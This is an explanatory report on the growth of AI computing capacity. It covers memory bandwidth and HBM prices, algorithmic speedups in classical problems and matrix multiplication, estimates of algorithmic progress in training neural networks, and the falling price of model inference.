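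Stacking memory chips has made bandwidth grow faster, but it still lags behind arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth rose 11-fold from Nvidia's A100 of 2020 to its Rubin generation of 2026, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. That is a doubling about every 1.7 years, much faster than the long-run rate. Over the same generations, the speed of arithmetic on short numbers rose at least 56-fold. Memory capacity has also grown, from 141 gigabytes on Nvidia's H200 to 288 on its B300, which leaves more room for users' caches.

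Arithmetic speed is therefore a poor measure of how much text the world's chips can produce. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. New chips have evidently become better suited to running models, although at peak they can still do arithmetic faster than their memory can supply the data.

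### The price of memory

HBM is expensive to make. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes how manufacturers have to etch and fill the vertical connections and add contacts to both sides of most of the chips. According to Epoch AI, HBM rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. The silicon that does the arithmetic accounted for only 13 to 14 percent. Halving the cost of that silicon would therefore reduce total component costs by about 7 percent, while doubling the price of memory would raise them by 63 percent.

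Memory prices have risen much more than that. AI chips used over 90 percent of all HBM produced in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that prices jumped in early 2026 because supply could not keep up. The shortage spread to ordinary DRAM, which the same companies make. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported that DRAM contract prices rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and another 40 percent in the third. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4 percent. The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold, although some of that could reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

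TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will make up 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Epoch's series on chip prices ends in 2025, so its growth of 49 percent a year does not include these increases.

The jump in prices comes from a shortage rather than a physical limit. New factories can relieve the shortage, but that may take some time. In November 2026 TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would keep rising through 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). It forecast increases of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter and at most 5 percent in each of the last two. It expected HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit that year, which would put the 288 gigabytes on a single chip at roughly $7,000 to $13,000. Counterpoint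 expected smaller increases in DRAM prices and a stable market by about the middle of 2027.

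## Faster algorithms for classical problems

In Leiserson's matrix experiment, the program became faster without doing less arithmetic. A better algorithm, or step-by-step method for solving a problem, can eliminate most of the arithmetic, but researchers have found no such improvement for many problems.

### Why large problems gain the most

A Fourier transform converts a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. The direct method combines every point of the signal with every frequency, so a signal of n points takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform separates the even-numbered points from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. It splits each half the same way until only single points are left. This takes log₂ n halvings, or about 20 for a million points, and each round of combining takes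 about n steps, so the total is about n × log₂ n.

| Points | Direct method | Fast method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million steps | 10,000 steps | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million |

At a billion steps a second, the direct method would take 32 years to process a billion points, and the fast method would take 30 seconds. The gain from a better algorithm grows with the size of the problem, whereas a chip that is twice as fast halves the time for a problem of any size.

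Algorithms also improve in jumps, because the full gain is available as soon as someone finds the new method. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give the example of finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. When Ulf Grenander posed this problem in 1977, the obvious method was to add up every possible run, which takes about n³ steps. Within two years, Grenander had reduced this to n² and Shamos to n log n. In 1982 Kadane found a method that goes through the list only once. For each number, it works out the best sum of a run ending there, which is either the number alone or the number plus the best sum ending just before it.

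For a list of a million numbers, the computation required fell by a factor of a trillion in five years. It has not fallen since and could hardly fall further, because a program has to read each number at least once.

### How often algorithms improve

To find out how typical such gains are, Sherry and Thompson searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with problem size. By this standard, families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. They then compared each family's yearly improvement with that of processors, as measured by SPEC scores from 1978 to 2017.

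| Problem size | Improvement of the median family, a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. In that 14 percent, the first algorithm typically took a number of steps that grew exponentially with the problem size n, such as 2ⁿ, and a later one needed only a fixed power of n, such as n³. For 100 items, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, too many for any computer, while n³ is a million.

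The survey covers only exact methods, so it misses progress in finding approximate answers. It also ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 50n steps counts the same as one that takes n. Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct the number of steps for 65 percent of the algorithm families, and for those, ignoring constant factors made almost no difference.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reviewed measured performance in logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. It found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, about half of that from faster computers. The factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing time spent on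 each record also rose about 10,000-fold, so Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from better algorithms.

She warned that people tend to report on the problems that have improved most. One of her cases was satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In competitions run on fixed hardware, programs for this problem improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. Surveys that chose their test problems afterwards showed much faster progress.

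Fichte, Hecher and Szeider later compared how much better hardware and better algorithms had helped in solving satisfiability problems. They ran programs from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that the two combinations solved about the same number of problems. Better algorithms and better hardware had therefore helped about equally over those 20 years.

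### Linear and integer programming

Companies use linear programming to find, for example, the cheapest production plan that meets their constraints. In integer programming, some quantities, such as the number of trucks, have to be whole numbers.

According to the mathematician Martin Grötschel, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. That is a 43-million-fold speedup, and he attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

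Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes what appears to be the experiment behind this claim. On a single computer, solving a model with 1.6 million variables took 29.8 days with software from 1988, 1.5 hours with a version from 1997 and 59 seconds with one from 2003. The algorithmic gain of about 43,500-fold was therefore measured, but the 82 years are probably an estimate, since 29.8 days times 1,000 is 82 years. This is also only one problem, and Grace thought it had very likely been chosen to show a large gain. The software still used the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, so the gain came from better ways of carrying out that method.

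In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran the leading solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer, and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each of many problems. Better algorithms made linear programs about nine times as fast to solve and integer programs about 50 times. To measure the hardware gain separately, they ran old software on a Pentium III and on the modern computer, which was about 20 times as fast. Together, better algorithms and hardware made solving about 180 times as fast for linear programs and 1,000 times for integer programs. Over 20 years, the average gain was 12 percent a year from algorithms for linear programs, 22 percent a year from algorithms for integer programs, and 16 percent a year from hardware.

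The 50-fold figure covers only problems that both generations of software could solve within a day. In the newest test set, 149 of the 240 problems were too hard for any old solver to finish in that time, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in less than two minutes. The average gain depends on how researchers count such failures. Koch and colleagues showed that changing the time limit and the penalty for missing it could produce a reported gain anywhere from 37-fold to 8,125-fold.

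Published averages for solver speedups vary widely. Bixby reports a 29,530-fold speedup between the 1991 and 2007 versions of one solver, CPLEX, on 1,852 integer programs. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that found an average of only 68-fold between the same two versions. The time limit in Lodi's study probably explains much of the gap. The 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within the limit, so comparing the two versions directly understates how slow it was. Bixby instead multiplied the speedups from each version to the next. Solver companies also have a reason to prefer large numbers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the head of the solver company Gurobi designed one such benchmark and analyzed the results.

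Integer programs gained more than linear ones because their solvers had more unnecessary work to remove. A solver starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement. If the best plan uses 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most three trucks and another with at least four, then repeats the process on each case. It can drop any case that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far. Newer solvers find good plans earlier and add constraints that rule out fractional answers, so they have fewer cases to examine. On one problem, the number of cases fell from 687,056 to 915, and the new solver on the new computer was 13,700 times as fast as the old solver on the old one. On another problem, the same change brought only a 33-fold gain, and the hardware alone could explain most of it.

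Faster computers cannot replace such improvements in algorithms. The old solvers solved only 14 more problems when Koch and colleagues gave them a full day instead of two hours.

### Lower bounds

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do much better than the existing ones. Sorting is the standard example. A program that sorts by comparing two items at a time gets one of two answers from each comparison, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possible orders. A million items have 1,000,000! possible orders (the product of all whole numbers up to a million), so the program needs at least log₂(1,000,000!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.49 million. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, needs at most about 18.95 million, so a better method could cut the worst-case number of comparisons by at most about 2.4 percent.

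Few problems have a proven limit so close to the best known method. An algorithm that hasn't been improved for decades may be optimal, or researchers may have missed a better one. Lower bounds are hard to prove even for simple tasks. In November 2026 a model at OpenAI proved that the number of logic gates needed to check whether all items in a list are different grows faster than the length of the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all earlier bounds of this type were only proportional to the length.

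### Algorithms found by AI

AI systems have begun to find new algorithms, most notably for multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. The entries can themselves be matrices, so applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, reduced this to 48. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, matching the best known result for 38 and improving on it for 14.

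AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, which take more work to multiply than ordinary ones. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a method that doesn't need them. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) then reduced the number of other operations, mostly additions, to 204. The table compares this version with the schoolbook method and an efficient form of Strassen's. In the last column, each entry of the 4x4 matrices is itself a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, and the schoolbook method multiplies these blocks.

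| Method for 4-by-4 matrices | Multiplications | Other operations | Total, single numbers | Total, large blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 48 | 112 | 128 billion |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | 165 | 214 | 98 billion |
| 48 multiplications | 48 | 204 | 252 | 96 billion |

When applied to single numbers, the new method takes more than twice as many operations as the schoolbook method. It is worthwhile only for large blocks, because multiplying two of them takes about 2,000 times as many operations as adding them. Even then, it saves only 2 percent compared with Strassen's method, and moving the extra intermediate results through memory could easily outweigh that saving.

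Theorists care more about the exponent ω, where the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. The schoolbook method gives 3 and Strassen's gives 2.81. By 2023 researchers had lowered the best known value to 2.371866. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered it to 2.371177 in August 2026. In October an OpenAI model reached 9/4, or 2.25, and Shpilka (2026) explained the method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November OpenAI published a paper arguing that the exponent is exactly 9/4, though many theorists had hoped it would be 2. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, a computer has checked part of the proof.

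For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371177 to 2.25 would cut the work about fivefold if the constant factors were equal. But the methods behind the earlier records had such large constants that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of them. Because the exponent does not include these constants, the new one does not guarantee a saving at any size people use.

The same caution applies to another OpenAI result from October 2026. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the work of solving a basic form of satisfiability must grow exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. The disproof means that better methods exist for large enough formulas, but those formulas may be far larger than any that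 occur in practice.

Large algorithmic gains are common, but an average rate is a poor guide to progress on a particular problem. The trillionfold gain in finding the largest sum averages 87 percent a year from 1977 to 2021, but all of it came by 1982. For matrix multiplication, a forecast based on past progress would have underestimated the gain. The exponent fell by about 0.0002 a year between 2023 and August 2026, then by 0.12 in about two months. If the November proof is correct, the exponent cannot fall any further.

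## Training neural networks with less computation

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly running it on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting its weights to reduce them. Unlike sorting a list, training has no exact point at which it is finished. To measure progress in training methods, researchers therefore choose a level of performance and compare how much computation different methods need to reach it. They usually measure computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. If an old method needs ten times as much computation as a new one, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

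### Image recognition

AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation later networks needed to match its accuracy. They trained open-source versions of these networks until each one's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the test images, as AlexNet's did. They calculated the computation used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of training images and the number of passes through them.

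By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less computation to train than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as many operations per pass.

The exact figure depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the weight adjustments shrank during training, which often made the newer networks two to four times as efficient.

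### Language models

Language models learn to predict the next token in a text. Researchers measure a model's errors with the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model would have a loss of 0.69 if it always gave the right token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it always gave it one quarter.

Anson Ho and colleagues did not retrain old language models for *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results instead, added 25 tests of their own, and ended up with 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. All the tests used Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from a formula for the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

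loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the losses from having a finite model and finite data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods multiply the effective values of N and D each year, each by its own fixed factor, and estimated those factors from the data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two factors together give the yearly saving in computation.

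"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, though the paper's data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Over the same period, the computation used for training grew about a millionfold, so using more computation contributed more than better methods did.

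The estimate has two weaknesses. Newer models were usually trained with more computation as well as better methods, so the two effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that a year of progress saves the same proportion of computation in training runs of every size.

### From LSTMs to transformers

The biggest change in this period was in the design of the networks. Many language models of the mid-2010s were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a design from 1997. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At each token it calculates several gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, from the token and its own previous output. It then updates each number in its memory:

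new memory = keep gate × old memory + write gate × new content

Another gate controls how much of the memory goes into the output, which the model uses to predict the next token.

Each update needs the result of the previous one, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many arithmetic units the chip has. Developers can process many texts in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the number of steps for each text. Early information also tends to fade. If the keep gate stays at 0.99, only 0.7 percent of the original content is left after 500 tokens.

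The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, replaces this running memory with attention. For every token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It scores a token's query against the key of that token and each earlier one by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. To turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent. The network then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values, which can draw on a token 500 places back as easily as on the previous one.

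During training, the whole text is available, so a chip can calculate the queries, keys and values of all tokens at the same time. It can then compare the tokens in a few large matrix multiplications, the operation GPUs do best. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to 50 million for 10,000. The transformer also can't process all tokens in parallel when it generates text, because it produces them one at a time.

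Compute-equivalent gains count operations, so they leave out much of the benefit of working in parallel. If an LSTM leaves most of a chip idle, only the arithmetic it does is counted. Even by this measure, the transformer was a large improvement. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated a 7.2-fold gain for language modelling, with a range of 3.3 to 46.

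### Removing the improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions account for the 22,000-fold gain. They first ran ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system with an older version to see how much worse the system gets. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

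| Newer method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Setting the size of the adjustment separately for each weight (AdamW) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to encode the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which transforms the numbers within a layer | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for shrinking the adjustments | under 1.05 |

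Multiplying the gains from separate changes overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues returned four parts of the transformer to their early versions at once. The separate results implied that it would need 3.55 times as much computation, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Their modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this loss, less than the predicted 21.7 times. They suggest that the parts of each design suit one another. A Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

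Some inventions are hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for these from other research. Even counting better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total gain at this scale was less than 100-fold.

### Different slopes

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million weights to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss it reached with a given amount of computation C, after subtracting 1.9 for the loss that no model can avoid:

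LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as the computing budget grows, so its advantage increases. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. By extrapolation, the advantage was about 77-fold at the budgets of 2017. The transformer with the four older parts had almost the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089, so those parts had little effect on how fast the loss falls with more computation.

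Earlier studies disagreed. Gundlach and colleagues cite one on speech that also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, but several others found that new designs hardly changed the slope.

### Balancing the model and the data

Developers also made training more efficient by changing how they divided computation between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that model size should grow much faster than data. By their rule, a developer with ten times as much computation should train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), their 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-weight Gopher with the same amount of training computation.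 Gopher was trained on only a quarter as much data.

The loss formula explains why. With the constants Hoffmann's team estimated, the part of the loss that training can reduce is 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. The table compares a model of Gopher's size, trained on 300 billion tokens, with a model a quarter as large, trained on four times as many tokens.

| Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited model size | Loss from limited data | Total |
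|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 70 billion | 1,200 billion | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The larger model gained very little from its size and would have benefited much more from training on more text. Kaplan's team had worked with small models, where the two rules give similar results, and had left some of the weights out of their count. Following their rule wasted more computation as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the new rule gave a 3.7-fold saving for typical budgets of 2023, which fits Ho and colleagues' estimate of two- to fourfold for the largest models. The 3.7-fold figure is an upper estimate in one respect, because it assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, and nobody knows how many were.

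### Adding up the gains

The next table shows each change's share of the total gain at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. The gains multiply, so the last column gives shares of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
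| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two large changes account for 88 percent of the total. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes mostly from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total. Better data, which the table leaves out, could explain part of the difference.

The figure of 352 is very uncertain. The largest experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their curves across five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The first version of their paper put the total at 6,930. They also note that researchers spent years learning how to train transformers at different sizes, and that similar work on LSTMs might have improved the LSTM slope.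 The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with the computing budget, at least for small models, but weak evidence for how large that advantage has become.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

An advantage that grows with the budget can make a single invention look like continuous progress. Suppose the reducible loss is a × C^(−s) for an old method and b × C^(−t) for a new one, and t is larger than s. To match a new model trained with a budget of C, the old method needs a budget C_old for which a × C_old^(−s) = b × C^(−t). Solving for C_old and dividing by C gives

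gain = k × C^(t/s − 1)

where k does not depend on the budget. For the LSTM and the transformer, t/s − 1 is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. The training budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or 1.73, each year. Gundlach and colleagues' own extrapolation gives a similar rate, about 63 percent a year.

A company could therefore have adopted the transformer in 2018, changed nothing afterwards except its budget, and still appeared to make rapid algorithmic progress for as long as its budget kept growing. The apparent rate of progress also depends on which method the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts transformer is always twice as efficient as an ordinary one, so a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models shows no progress compared with ordinary transformers, even though it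 improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs.

This may have affected the estimate of eight months. Ho and colleagues assumed that switching to a transformer reduces the loss by the same percentage at every budget. If transformers help more at larger budgets, that extra advantage could appear in their results as progress over time. They also tested versions of their formula in which the exponents differed or changed over the years, but these fitted the data about as well as the main version, so it isn't possible to tell from the data which version is right.

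*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, calculates how much difference this makes. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper, it finds that training efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the growing budgets of the time, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The required computation halved about every seven months at growing budgets and about every 13 months at the constant one. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so later progress at a constant budget was much slower still.

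Forethought also points out that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models may grow with the amount of training computation. Two other studies disagree about the size of the advantage, with one putting it at sevenfold for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰ FLOP, but both found that it increases with computation. If they are right, Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of the progress depended on using more computation.

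### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using different combinations of recipes and texts, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

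At the largest budget, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger part of the web, and its creators trained a separate program to select the text most likely to improve a model.

The two gains multiply to 44, but the combined improvement from 2019 to 2025 was only about 15-fold, or 57 percent a year. Gundlach's results help explain the small gain from recipes. All the recipes were for transformers, so the experiment leaves out the largest improvement in design.

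Good data may also matter less for large models. Poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb more text of mixed quality. Strict selection leaves less text, so developers must repeat it more. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering shrank as computation increased, until not filtering worked best. Patel and Han add that many changes to model design were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure.

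The choice of test also matters. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed set of ordinary texts, while Patel and Han used questions and answers. Developers can choose training data that resembles benchmark questions, so better data probably raises benchmark scores more than it improves predictions of Wikipedia articles.

### How fast is progress each year?

Published estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. Some of the disagreement is about statistics. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that Ho and colleagues' analysis can mislead because companies know how good their methods are when they decide how much data and computation to use. If companies with better methods use less data, data appears less useful than it is, and the analysis attributes too much of the improvement to the passing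 of time. If they use more data, the analysis attributes too little to it.

Experiments put the exponent for data, β in the loss formula, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' data gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill roughly calculates that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate ninefold. Halving the computation would then take about six years instead of eight months. He warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

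The full correction is hard to believe because it would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, and Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger gain between LSTMs and transformers even in their small experiments. But Whitfill's argument is a good reason to doubt the precision of any rate that comes only from a list of published models.

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with existing models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that, when released, had reached that score with the least training computation. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year by the median of these lines, and about 60-fold by an average he weighted using his own judgment.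 Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Matching a level of performance is easier than reaching it first, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of the model it copied and took 3 percent as much computation to train. But estimates of this kind leave out the computation needed to train the larger model first.

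Trend lines fitted to so few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training computation. At that pace, the computation required would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. The gap may instead exist because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of computation for its performance.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study that Ho also worked on, combined many benchmarks into one scale. It estimated the effect of computation from Meta's Llama models and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. It assumed that progress is the same at every budget, because there was too little data to test this.

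*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training computation of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress reduced the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the study period, which were about 1.6 years apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

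The table lists the estimates. A figure of 2 means that the computation needed for the same result halves in a year.

| Source | What it measures | Reduction factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, newer data and recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains extrapolated from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
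| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on one benchmark, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks, main method | 6 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

In February 2026, Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that his best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Unlike most of the estimates in the table, his guess is meant to cover all training, including the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason. He and a colleague had earlier found that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks, although they cost more to run.

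Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce so much progress. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data and gains that grow with the computation budget both play a large part. Growing budgets cannot be the whole explanation, because models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data is a more likely cause of that improvement.

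It is therefore plausible that the computation needed to match the performance of existing models falls several-fold a year. For a developer with a fixed budget who cannot learn from a stronger model, the evidence suggests slower progress. Mertens and colleagues found a similar difference between old and new levels of performance. The least computation that major developers needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. But the best models of early 2025 used nearly 5,000 times as much computation as the best models of two years earlier, and computation accounted for 80 to 90 percent of their performance.

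## The price of a fixed level of AI reasoning

Developers train a model once, but running it, which is called inference, costs money every time. The simplest guide to that cost is the fixed-level price, the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that this price has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

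### Paying by the token

Most providers charge by the token, with one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for those it writes. Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking* gives the usual formula for the cost of a query:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The price per token was a fair guide to the cost of an answer when most models wrote answers of similar length. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens working through a problem before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too.

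A model with a lower price per token can cost more per question if it writes more tokens. If a model costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 200-token question with a 300-token answer costs $0.0005 + $0.003, or $0.0035. If a reasoning model costs a fifth as much per token, $0.50 and $2, but writes 8,000 tokens to answer the same question, the total is $0.0001 + $0.016, or $0.0161, which is 4.6 times as much.

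Token prices can also be misleading because of how researchers group the models. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that input prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. But Du defined flagships as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens. A model drops out of the group when it becomes cheaper than that, so the group's average can't fall below $5.

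### A 13-fold fall each year

Roodman avoided both problems by pricing whole answers and holding the score constant. For each date and score, he looked for the cheapest way to reach that score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, and games such as chess. Users can choose how long many models reason, so he compared these settings as well as the models.

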